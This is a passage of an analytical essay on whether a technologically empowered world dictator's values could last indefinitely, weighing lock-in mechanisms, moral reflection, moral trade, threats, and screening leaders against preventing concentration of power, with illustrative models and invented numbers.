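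A ruler might also avoid dying. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, could upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Alternatively, a ruler might design his subjects. MacAskill thinks most people in a future dictatorship would be more likely to support the regime sincerely than to hate it secretly, because their ruler would have chosen their preferences. Knowing they would never rebel, he wouldn't need to spy on them.

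Fewer outside shocks would also help a ruler's values last. New inventions have often upset old regimes, but a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face few such shocks. Conquest might also become impossible. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

A ruler wouldn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure itself for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. Ten such periods cover more than 10,000 years. If the government had a 10% chance of losing control in each period, it would have about a 35% chance of getting through all ten, and would still lose control eventually. But if that chance started at 10% and halved each period, the government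 would have about an 81% chance of never losing control. So permanent control requires the risk to fall very quickly, and whether it would is largely a guess.

### Doubts about permanence

Stopping ageing would not be enough by itself to keep dictators in power indefinitely. 80,000 Hours reports that Caplan thinks a Stalin who didn't age would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia, while the futurist Anders Sandberg disagrees. He modelled past dictatorships as if their leaders didn't age, and found that the leaders would have ruled for only about four years longer on average than the roughly twelve they actually did. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, often early in their rule.

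Unlike the average dictator, Stalin had been in power for decades and had killed most of his plausible rivals. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, personalist rulers who have lasted 20 years most often leave power by dying in office (40% of cases), followed by protests (20%) and civil war (13%). Ending death from old age would remove the main way these rulers leave power, but not the others.

Over long periods, small differences in the remaining yearly risk of losing power greatly change a ruler's chance of keeping it. This table assumes that the yearly risk stays constant.

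| Yearly chance of losing power | Chance of still ruling after 100 years | Chance of still ruling after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.3% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.03% | 97% | 74% |

Caplan's estimate for Stalin implies a yearly danger of about 0.3%. That is optimistic about Stalin's prospects but not absurd, and even at that rate he would probably be gone within a thousand years.

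A commenter on *Against immortality*, a forum post about the dangers of life extension, gives a good reason not to rely on Sandberg's average. Perhaps 2% of dictators would learn how to stay firmly in power for a thousand years or more, and we have too little data to rule this out. If the other 98% ruled for 12 years each, that 2% would account for over 60% of all the years dictators spent in power.

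The mechanisms also have problems. Stalin's copies might not get along. If he wanted power for himself, each copy might want to be the one in charge, and each would know how ruthless the others were. Copying works better for a ruler who cares about a cause, since his copies would all want the same thing. Selfish values may therefore be harder to lock in this way than fanatical ones.

The difficulty for an AI guardian would be applying the constitution to things its author never imagined. Madison's ghost could report what Madison thought about free speech in 1789, but would have to decide for the first time what those views imply for digital minds. Even if the original AI never changed, its answers could lead the regime somewhere the ruler would have hated. That would limit the ruler's control, but it wouldn't give control back to anyone else.

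Other countries might prevent a world dictatorship from arising. The researcher Stephen Clare estimates a chance of only about 1 in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely, partly because nearly every other country would have a reason to oppose it. In a discussion that accompanies *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus replies that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He also thinks the focus should be on partial control rather than control of the whole world. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's output, and a group of them might keep a similar share of the future. He gives a considerably higher chance, perhaps above 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a non-trivial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering there. Another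 participant doubted that the present alliance of autocracies would last, because its members share no ideology.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If so, we can't say that a ruler's values would last forever. But a billion years is long enough for them to matter enormously, so the objection has little bearing on whether we should care who the ruler is.

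Given these doubts, it looks far from certain that a ruler's values would last forever, even after a successful coup. But the chance isn't negligible, because a ruler who wanted his values to last would have much better tools than any past dictator, such as guards who would never change their minds. The pharaoh Akhenaten, who had no such guards, suppressed the worship of Egypt's old gods, but after his death his successors restored it and tore down many of his monuments.

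### Whether a secure ruler would have less reason to do harm

Lasting rule would be less frightening if rulers tended to improve. One reason for hope, according to Davidson, is that people with dark traits often behave badly as a means to something else. A ruler who already controls the world and has wonderful technology has less reason to cheat or frighten anyone. If rulers need purges and bribes to stay in power, as selectorate theory implies, a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would no longer need them.

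Nobody has ever been that secure, so we can't test the idea directly, but the nearest evidence is discouraging. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression rose most towards the end of the reigns of rulers who died in office. In hindsight, these were the safest dictators in the sample, but they couldn't have known that at the time, and repression may have kept them safe. In 2005, Karimov used lethal force against protesters in the city of Andijan, and he ruled for another 11 years.

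Caplan's reading of history counts against Davidson's hope more directly. In *The totalitarian threat* he estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the 20th century, but argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. He thinks the rest was mainly meant to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. A secure ruler could want that just as much as an insecure one.

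He might not need violence to get it, however. If Mao had been able to design peasants who loved working for the commune, he would have had no reason to beat them into working. So advanced technology could make even this kind of cruelty pointless, although designing people to serve their ruler would not be kind either. Cruelty for pleasure or revenge is different, because the ruler wants the suffering itself and security gives him more freedom to cause it.

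A secure ruler also has fewer reasons to treat people well. Olson's stationary bandit protects the peasants because he takes a share of their harvest. If machines did all the work, a selfish ruler would lose nothing by letting his subjects starve.

A ruler who could live for a very long time might never feel secure enough. Suppose he expects to rule for a million years unless someone overthrows him. A plot with a one-in-a-million chance of success would then shorten his reign by a year on average. If he cared nothing about villagers, he would lock up a village to prevent it. Davidson's argument is therefore most convincing for a ruler who cares at least a little about other people, because even a small amount of concern would outweigh a tiny danger.

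### Whether great wealth would make him generous

A second hope is that a ruler with even this small amount of concern for others should eventually start to spend on them, as he grows richer and runs out of things to buy for himself. Most people have both selfish and altruistic wants, and the selfish ones are easier to satisfy. A ruler with nine palaces would get little more pleasure from a tenth, but the tenth village to get clean water needs it as much as the first did.

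A simple model makes the effect look dramatic. Let *c* be what a ruler spends on himself each year and *g* what he gives away, both in billions of dollars, and suppose that his satisfaction is

ln *c* + *g*.

If the ruler spends *c* billion dollars a year on himself, an extra dollar for himself is worth 1/*c* to him, while an extra dollar for others is always worth 1. He therefore keeps the first billion and gives away the rest. With $2 billion a year he gives away half, and with $1 trillion he gives away 99.9%. Even if he cared a hundred times less about others, he would keep $100 billion of the trillion and give away the other 90%.

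MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that most resources would go to whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied, but they deny that these must be altruistic. Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss are twice as good as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of himself as possible. He might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more and more shrines to himself. Others want to outdo a rival, so they want more if the rival catches up, however much they already have.

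The result changes if the ruler in the model also wants monuments and never tires of them. If a dollar spent on monuments is worth 1.01 to him and a dollar given away is worth 1, he spends all the surplus on monuments and gives nothing away, although he cares almost as much about other people. Real wants are probably less neat, and a real ruler might eventually tire of monuments. But the model shows that we can infer little from a ruler caring somewhat about others unless we also know what else he wants without limit.

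Rivalry might matter less for a sole ruler than for a billionaire, because the ruler would have nobody left to outdo. Vanity seems more worrying, given Leopold's palaces and the strongmen's high ratings for narcissism.

As a rough check on whether wealth makes people generous, MacAskill and Moorhouse look at how much billionaires give. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or around 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not raise the share people give by much.

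The figure is also weak evidence that billionaires' selfish wants are endless, because they don't spend most of the other 94% on themselves. They leave much of it invested, often in companies they want to control, and some plan to give it away when they die. But the figure does suggest that people who have run out of things to buy may prefer to keep their wealth and power rather than use them to help others, which is a reason to worry about dictators.

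Althaus is more hopeful about ordinary selfishness. He thinks most people care somewhat about animal welfare, but not enough to give up meat, and that technology could greatly reduce the sacrifice such choices require. A reader replied that technology can also make cruelty easier, as factory farming did. Both points seem right. The argument from abundance works best where kindness requires almost no sacrifice from the ruler and he has no project that conflicts with it.

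Abundance does not help when a ruler wants others to suffer. If a sadist never tired of hurting people, or a zealot thought every extra year of punishment for sinners was a further good, greater wealth would let them cause more suffering.

### Wanting to do good, whatever it is

The third hope is that a ruler with superb AI advisers would find out what is good and then do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts of their essay believed something like this. If those readers are right, even a world dictatorship would have a good chance of producing an excellent future.

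For this to happen, the ruler must want to do good in a particular sense. Philosophers distinguish between wanting the good *de re* ("of the thing") and *de dicto* ("of what is said"). Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she could do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she wants the good only *de re*, meaning that she wants a thing that happens to be good or that she thinks is good. If she would change course because she also wants to do whatever is best, she wants the good *de dicto* as well.

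Better advice can correct Alice's aims only if she has the second kind of motive. Without it, an adviser can teach her how to help the poor more effectively but can't persuade her to care about something else by proving that it matters more. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people today mostly want more of the things they like, including their own power, and rarely act as though they were deeply ignorant about morality and keen to learn more.

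Politicians can already get many kinds of advice, but they tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. They ask these advisers how to carry out their plans and seldom ask whether their own basic values are wrong. A ruler could treat AI advisers the same way, and one who had just taken over the world would have no voters or critics to make him do otherwise.

A ruler might also reject the results of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. Most people would buy it even if they suspected that, after countless years of careful thought, they would see no reason to put their partner above a stranger and would spend the money differently. An adviser could try to explain the reasoning to the ruler, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of study might mean nothing to him now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this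 to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

### What a ruler could learn about morality

If the ruler does reflect, whether he ends up with the right values depends partly on whether there are any right values to find. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this.

If moral realism is true, a ruler's brilliant advisers might discover the moral truth. But it need not resemble what people already want, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to strike most people as strange or even alien. How the ruler would respond depends on how moral beliefs affect motives. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it, so the ruler might accept his advisers' proof and carry on as before. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily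 gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, the ruler has a reason not to hear the proof, much as someone who wants to keep his money may avoid a lecture on what he owes to charity.

If moral anti-realism is true, there is a smaller gap between what a person morally ought to do and what he already cares about. On one such view, the right values for somebody are the ones he would hold after ideal reflection. But different people need not reach the same values this way. A dictator could reflect perfectly by his own standards and arrive at values that the rest of us, after equally perfect reflection, would find worthless.

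People might still disagree about a great deal after correcting all their factual mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If their answers to ten yes-or-no questions of this sort were unrelated, they would agree on all ten only about one time in a thousand. They might also reflect differently, for example by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions.

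Shared human nature makes people's answers less random than that, and people do agree about a lot today. But much of that agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

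This is a good argument against expecting a reflective dictator to produce nearly the best possible future, but a much weaker argument for expecting a terrible one. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best will still agree that nobody should be tortured. Reflection could also remove some of the worst aims, because many rest on factual errors, such as Hitler's belief that Jews were plotting against Germany.

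The argument also applies to everybody. A randomly chosen citizen who became ruler of the world would be just as likely to lack a *de dicto* motive, or to end up with strange values. To show that dictators are worse in this respect, we need a reason to think their values are unusually hard to correct.

### A sadist and a zealot with perfect advice

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus is most worried about malevolence and ideological fanaticism, because they can lead people both to resist reflection and to see harm as good. Fanatical ideologies forbid questions and treat doubt as evil. Malevolent people who approve of their own malevolence may see empathy as a weakness, and so not want to acquire it.

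If a sadist took over the world, even an adviser that never made a mistake couldn't improve his values by correcting his beliefs, because he isn't confused about anything. The adviser could tell him exactly how much his victims suffer, but he would only learn that he is getting what he wants.

A ruler who disliked his own cruelty could ask his adviser to change his brain, which would give him a far better chance of becoming decent than any sadist has today. But he could also use the same technology to make his cruelty permanent if he was proud of it.

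The adviser might still limit the damage by offering him convincing imitation victims that felt nothing. This would satisfy a sadist who enjoyed only the sight of suffering or the feeling of power, but not one who cared whether the pain was real.

A zealot's values seem more likely to improve, since he usually has false beliefs that a perfect adviser could correct if the zealot listened. But some zealots want an AI that will serve their faith without examining it. Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works on risks from AI, imagining someone who builds an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it".

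MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to choose their own beliefs precisely, and that a religious zealot might choose to be so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might do the same to prove his loyalty to the party.

Even an immortal ruler, then, might never abandon bad values. Suppose that each year a zealot has a 1% chance of losing his faith and a 3% chance of deciding to make it permanent. However long he lives, he has only about a 25% chance of losing it before making it permanent. He would have to reconsider early, when he had just won power and was probably least inclined to doubt himself.

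Althaus raises the still worse possibility that a fanatic who learned his beliefs were false might think giving them up was the greatest possible evil, and use his AI to make the world match them. For example, he could create a hell after learning that none existed. Few believers would want to do this, but in the survey, more than a tenth of respondents in every country gave consistently extreme answers about eternal punishment, which suggests that more than a handful of people would. Such a fanatic would be about as hard to correct as the proud sadist, because he wants the wicked to suffer for its own sake.

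Most dictators have probably been neither sadists nor zealots of this extreme sort. A ruler like Leopold, who was mainly greedy, vain and indifferent, would have no particular reason to resist his adviser, but also little reason to consult it about morality. The best hope with such a ruler is that kindness comes to require so little sacrifice that even slight concern for other people is enough. If he has no such concern, he could use perfect security, unlimited wealth and flawless advice only to get more of what he already wanted.

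## What a future under one ruler would be worth

A ruler who kept his power forever, and whose values never improved, would decide what became of almost everything. The loss would be *A* − *D*, where *A* is now the worth of a future in which many people share power, and *D* is still its worth under the dictator. Part of this loss comes from his values and part from the fact that one person rules alone. To separate the two, imagine a third future in which a lottery picks one adult from the whole world to rule for good. If that future is worth *R*, then

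*A* − *D* = (*A* − *R*) + (*R* − *D*).

The loss from concentrating power is *A* − *R*, the value lost when one ordinary person, chosen by lottery, rules the world instead of many people. The loss from worse values is *R* − *D*, the further value lost when the ruler is someone who fought his way to power instead of the lottery winner. If absolute power corrupts, it would corrupt the lottery winner too, so most of that damage is part of the loss from concentrating power.

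### An invented example

Let the best possible future be worth 1, and a future with little that is valuable or terrible be worth 0. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of people would pursue the best future if they ruled, and 2% would pursue a future worth −1, which is as bad as the best is good. Everyone else would produce a future worth about 0, because on a demanding moral view even a pleasant world achieves only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

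A future under a random ruler is then worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 on average. If everyone instead gets an equal share of the world's resources and never trades, and value is proportional to resources, then 1% of the resources produce the best results and 2% the worst, so this future is also worth −0.01. Concentrating power doesn't change the average value here, but it adds variance. One ruler brings a 2% chance that the whole future is terrible, while equal shares make 2% of it terrible for certain.

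If the 1% can trade their way to half of all the attainable value, the value of shared power changes to 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. Selection affects the value of a future under one ruler. If a person who wins absolute power has only a 0.5% chance of pursuing the best future and a 10% chance of pursuing the worst, a future under that person is worth 0.005 − 0.10 = −0.095.

| Who controls the future | Value from the best aims | Value from the worst aims | Total |
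|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without trade | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Everyone, with trade | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| One random person | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| A dictator who won power | 0.005 | −0.10 | −0.095 |

The total loss from the dictator, compared with shared power and trade, is 0.575. Concentration of power accounts for 0.49 of this and worse values for 0.085. But the 0.49 depends entirely on the assumption about trade. If the 1% could secure less than about 9.5% of the attainable value, worse values would cause a larger loss than concentration.

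Worse values reduce the expected value of the future almost entirely by making it more likely that the ruler is one of the few people who would pursue a terrible future. Raising the chance of the worst future from 2% to 10% reduces expected value by 0.08. Halving the chance of the best future reduces it by 0.005, one-sixteenth as much, because that chance was already small.

An increase of that size doesn't require strong selection. In the bell-curve model of one-in-a-million winners, the least benevolent 2% of people make up about 10% of the winners if the correlation between benevolence and success is −0.16, and about 4% if it is −0.07. However, most people in the bottom 2% for benevolence probably don't want a future full of suffering, so 2% and 10% may both be too high as estimates of the share who do.

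### Moral trade

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different values that leaves each side's values better served. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Annie worries about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob recycles and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved.

The same could happen on a much larger scale. Suppose most people want a comfortable, fairly familiar utopia in the Milky Way and care little about other galaxies, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The small group could give up its share of the Milky Way in return for all the other galaxies, and both sides would get nearly all they wanted. People can also use the same resources to satisfy different values. If some care only about bliss and others only about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

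MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make such deals easier, because it could find them, negotiate them with little effort and enforce the contracts. They also think people would still have reasons to trade once technology had advanced as far as it could. Some would want beautiful places while others wanted habitable ones, and some would be more willing than others to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens might already occupy.

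A world dictator has no reason to trade with other people, because he can take anything they own. They may have excellent plans for the distant galaxies, but they can't bargain for the chance to carry them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that concentrating power also makes it less likely that anyone who holds it has the right moral view.

That alone doesn't make concentration worse on average. Ten people chosen at random are less likely than a million to include someone with the right view, but if they do include one, that person has a tenth of all the power. The expected share of power held by people with the right view is the same in both cases. Smaller groups are worse only if a little power held by such people achieves a lot and further power adds less, as moral trade implies. For example, if 1% of the power can secure half the attainable value, having all of it is at most twice as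 good.

### How many people would need to share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explores this with a simple model of three kinds of powerful people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" also want unlimited resources, but for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers" mainly want a good life nearby. In an auction, easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbours, and the other two groups divide up the rest cheaply. The model measures the value of the future by the bodhisattvas' share of the rest.

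If bodhisattvas and rivals occur at rates *p* and *q*, the expected value with *N* powerholders is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>].

In the middle column below, both rates are 1 in 10,000, as in one of Forethought's examples. The last column adds "destroyers", whom Forethought also considers, at a rate of 1 in a million. A single destroyer can ruin everything, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads across the universe.

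| People who share power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

After considering several such models, Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best. It thinks the true figure is probably higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad selection that often comes with it. It also doubts that one destroyer could ruin everything, since the others could demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system.

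The upper end of this range is mostly guesswork. Forethought estimates that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million is a bodhisattva. If one in four were, a few dozen powerholders would be plenty. But the model probably makes small groups look better than they are, because it treats powerholders as random draws from humanity. Ten people who seized power together might all come from one AI company or one government, and they could easily share moral blind spots.

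A group can also gain from trade when nobody in it has especially good values. Suppose that each powerholder most wants monuments to himself, but values a dollar spent on something everyone cares about, such as preventing disease, at 1% of a dollar spent on his monuments. A sole ruler would build monuments, and so would each of ten rulers, because even if all ten paid for disease prevention, each would get only ten cents' worth of value for every dollar he gave up. But if 1,000 powerholders agree to contribute a dollar each, each gets as much value as if $10 had been spent on his monuments, and the money goes to something much better.

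If each person values the shared good at a fraction *m* of his private one, a deal can benefit everyone only when there are more than 1/*m* people. This part of the case against concentrating power is more robust because it doesn't require anyone to be exceptionally good or to have found the correct moral theory, though it does require a way to hold people to their promises to contribute.

### Where trade achieves little

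Trade works well when people want different things, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it achieves much less when both sides want as many resources as possible and would use them in incompatible ways. For example, if two believers want everyone in the universe to worship different gods, each could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other believer, even though the believers have more in common with each other.

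This may be a serious limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that there would be about ten people with unlimited wants of some kind for every person with altruistic preferences. If everyone in the invented example's best 1% had such preferences, and had to share the distant resources equally with nine times as many other people, trade would secure them only a tenth of the attainable value. Shared power would then be worth 0.08 rather than 0.48. The loss from concentration would be 0.09, almost the same as the loss from worse values.

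The example also assumes that trade helps only people with the best aims, but a sadist who never tired of causing suffering would want distant galaxies too. If the best 1% and the worst 2% of people divided those galaxies in proportion to their numbers, shared power would be worth about −0.33, far worse than rule by one randomly chosen person. So trade is good for the world only if something stops people from buying the means to torture others.

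If power were shared, a ban on torture would be an obvious compromise, since most people dislike torture at least a little and few would give up much to keep it legal. A sadist might even accept payment to stop. A sadistic sole ruler would face no such ban, and nobody would have anything to pay him with. However, a majority that can ban torture can also ban things it merely finds strange. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that majority rule could prohibit what a minority values most, and the minority might be right. Shared power therefore needs rules that protect victims without letting the majority decide how everyone lives.

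A more optimistic view is that there will be few real conflicts to settle. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* includes the argument that selfish preferences are mostly about how one's own life goes, not about how matter is arranged across the universe. With so many resources, different people could live in different ways. If so, nearly everybody is an easygoer, which makes shared power look very good. It also makes a random ruler look better, since he could be satisfied with one solar system and leave the rest to others. But they would depend on his choosing to do so, whereas people who had power of their own could insist on a share.

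### Threats between powers

A sole ruler would end one danger that shared power creates, which is that people who can trade can also threaten one another. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She could demand resources from him and commit herself to mistreating huge numbers of animals if he refuses. If he gives in, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer, although nobody wanted their suffering for its own sake. People with good values might be especially easy to exploit, because they care about more victims and are less willing to make threats in return.

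Suppose that under shared power, threats that are carried out use up a fraction *f* of all resources and do as much harm per unit of resources as the worst futures in the example. If harms and benefits count equally, *f* would have to reach 49% before a random ruler was as good as shared power. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, *f* would only have to reach about 5%. Someone who gives great weight to suffering therefore can't assume that shared power is safer.

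Little research has been published on how likely such threats are, partly because researchers worry that publishing could encourage them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into the question in depth. They are also unsure whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, because any that expected to gain from extortion would have a reason to resist it.

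Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are less opposed to making threats than others are and less interested in peaceful bargaining. Comparing single rulers therefore misses some of the harm that worse values can do. Three ruthless dictators who divided the world might produce a worse future than any one of them ruling alone, because each would have the means and the temperament to threaten the others. So the benefits of sharing power depend partly on who shares it. Dividing power among many ordinary people, under a law that most of them support, is much safer than dividing it among a few warlords.

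### Public debate and moral progress

MacAskill also worries that one-person rule would remove some of the ways values improve. A dictator wouldn't have to argue with others or defend a view in public, as people have to now.

Part of the benefit seems to come from pressure rather than argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says most people know about the suffering of farm animals, or could easily find out, but don't care unless they face a lot of social pressure. Campaigners can embarrass voters and supermarkets, but a ruler who has nothing to fear from anyone could hear every argument for treating animals well and still do nothing.

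It's harder to tell how much past progress was due to debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several other explanations for the spread of liberal values. These values may have helped industrial economies grow, or countries may have adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely. They may also have spread because of who happened to win the major wars. And since we judge history by our own values, we are bound to some extent to see the changes that led to them as progress.

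Even if public debate has brought real moral progress, that progress may not continue. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by persuading, protesting and striking. Chickens can't do any of these, and people kill about 200 million of them every day. Future digital minds might be unable to protest either, if their designers make them enjoy serving. Strikes would also lose their force once machines did all the work, even in a democracy. So public debate has some long-run value, but its past successes are a poor guide to how much.

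Forethought expects a sole ruler to end up surrounded by people who depend on him and won't argue for values he doesn't already hold. It thinks increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between 10 and 100 would bring most of the benefit of having equals who disagree, provided they talk to each other. Larger numbers could help by including people with rare but important moral insights. Forethought thinks adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 would make little difference, because somebody would probably ask AI systems to develop the best case for every known set of values anyway.

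Dai doubts that any of this counts much against a dictator. He expects AI systems optimised for persuasion to replace human debate even if power remains widely spread, which would break whatever has made moral progress possible. If he is right, shared power loses part of its advantage. But a single ruler's AI could manipulate him too, and nobody else could overrule him. Under shared power, some people might resist the persuasion or use different AI systems.

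Dai also argues that a ruler wise enough to care about his own moral progress could create new institutions to support it, such as a group of critics who could question his values and whom he couldn't dismiss. This is possible, but Dai thinks most people are bad at reflecting, which implies that a random ruler would rarely be wise enough to do it. There is little reason to expect a usurper to be wiser.

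Dai's third reply is the most worrying for supporters of shared power. Competing groups may have no time for philosophy, or may reward whichever ideas help them win. He fears that they would miss opportunities far larger than ordinary trade. One of these is acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate, perhaps because they live in different universes, cooperate by reasoning about what the others would do. A dictator with no one on Earth to trade with might still trade this way, if he understood it.

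Competition could distort moral thinking, as it often distorts politics. But this is a reason for powerful groups to agree on limits, such as a long period in which nobody makes irreversible decisions about space. They could do this without giving one person control. A sole ruler would be free from the pressure of competition, but the outcome would then depend on whether he was interested in philosophy.

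### How the verdict depends on the moral view

The invented example uses a demanding moral view, on which value keeps growing with resources and very few people would create anything near the best. The relative size of the two losses is different under other moral views. The first row below repeats the example, and the other rows keep its assumptions except where stated.

| Moral view | Shared power with trade | Random ruler | Dictator who won power | Cost of concentration | Cost of worse values |
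|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms and benefits count equally | 0.48 | −0.01 | −0.095 | 0.49 | 0.085 |
| Harms count ten times as much | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.995 | 0.49 | 0.805 |
| Only harms count | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| A decent world is nearly the best possible | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

On views that weigh suffering heavily, the ruler's character matters most. If the worst futures are more than about six times as bad as the best future is good, a ruler's worse values do more harm than the concentration of power itself. If only harms count, the benefits of trade in the example disappear, though shared power could still be better than a random ruler if it led to an effective ban on cruelty. Althaus and Baumann think a malevolent world dictator would pose a serious risk of astronomical suffering because nobody would be left to restrain his sadism.

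The last row describes a bounded view, on which there is a limit to how good the future can be and a decent world comes close to it. The assumed chance of creating such a world is 60% for a random ruler and 40% for a dictator, and the chances of a terrible world are the same as before. Because many people would do well on this view, selection can greatly reduce the chance of a good outcome. Worse values lower the expected value by 0.28, of which 0.20 comes from having fewer decent rulers and 0.08 from the harmful tail. So the claim that selection matters mainly through the tail holds only when good outcomes are rare.

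Bounded views can also favour one ruler if they limit good and bad separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish these from views that add up all goods and bads before applying a limit. Suppose the same small share of the universe is enough to reach either limit. If everyone shares power and nothing stops the sadists, the future reaches both limits, and the two cancel out to zero. A random ruler would still be worth 0.58, because most rulers wouldn't create any hells. Anyone who holds such a view should want shared power only if it comes with a reliable way to prevent the worst abuses.

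On some moral views, one-person rule is wrong whatever the ruler wants. Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their lives at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is unfree, for example, because the master could start beating him tomorrow. On this view, even a benevolent world dictator wrongs everyone by holding that power, and the number of people who share power matters more than Forethought's models imply. A council of 10,000 might be large enough to capture nearly all the benefits of moral trade, but it would still dominate billions of other people.

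Republicans can accept that the ruler's values matter, since it is worse to be the slave of a cruel master than of a kind one. But someone who objects to domination itself would oppose a world dictatorship even if every calculation in the table came out in its favour.

### Screening leaders or preventing concentration

It would make sense to keep the wrong people away from power if the main danger is that one of them takes over, but if the main danger is anyone taking over at all, it would make more sense to stop power from becoming so concentrated.

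In the original example, perfect screening would make every dictator as good as a random ruler, which saves 0.085. Preventing a takeover and keeping power shared saves the full 0.575. Preventing 15% of takeovers is worth as much as perfectly screening everyone who carries one out. If harms count ten times as much, that 15% rises to 62%. This comparison assumes that stopping one would-be dictator leaves power shared. If another takes his place, only the difference between their values matters.

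Real screening would be far from perfect. Althaus and Baumann want tests of malevolence that are harder to manipulate than questionnaires. They consider ratings by former colleagues, background checks and, after much more research, measurements of brain activity while someone watches others in pain. But a charming person may have fooled his colleagues, and it may be unfair to judge people by brain scans rather than by their conduct. Governments could also misuse a test by declaring their opponents to be psychopaths.

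Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates for a powerful position are dangerous because they have the worst aims. A test that catches eight of them and wrongly rejects nine of the other 90 leaves 83 candidates, two of whom are dangerous. The dangerous share falls from 10% to 2.4%. But if the dangerous candidates have learned how to pass, and the test catches only three of them, the share falls only to 8%. The test might then do more harm than good by convincing people that whoever passed it was safe to trust with unlimited power.

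Screening also has to happen early, because nobody can make someone take a test once he is seizing power. It would be most useful for people who haven't yet gained the means to take over but might, such as candidates for high office, senior officers and the heads of leading AI projects. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* mentions making non-malevolence a condition for holding political office or controlling powerful new technologies. 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there. It also knows of very little existing work, so the first useful projects might be unusually valuable.

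Many more people already work on limiting power. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy may be among the best defences against malevolent leaders. These defences work whatever a leader's character, so nobody has to identify the sadist in advance. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is particularly important compared with preventing more gradual concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality. In its main model, going from a million powerholders to 100,000 loses almost no value, while going from 10,000 to one loses nearly all of it.

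AI systems could provide another such defence. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says he thinks the character of AI systems will matter in the near term mostly through its effect on problems such as the concentration of power. If AI systems refused to help anyone seize a country, any usurper, well-meaning or sadistic, would again need willing human supporters.

Keeping even part of the world out of a dictator's control has some value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the future as all or nothing, partly because different groups may divide its resources. If a dictator controls half the world, people in the other half can still trade and argue with each other, although he can threaten them.

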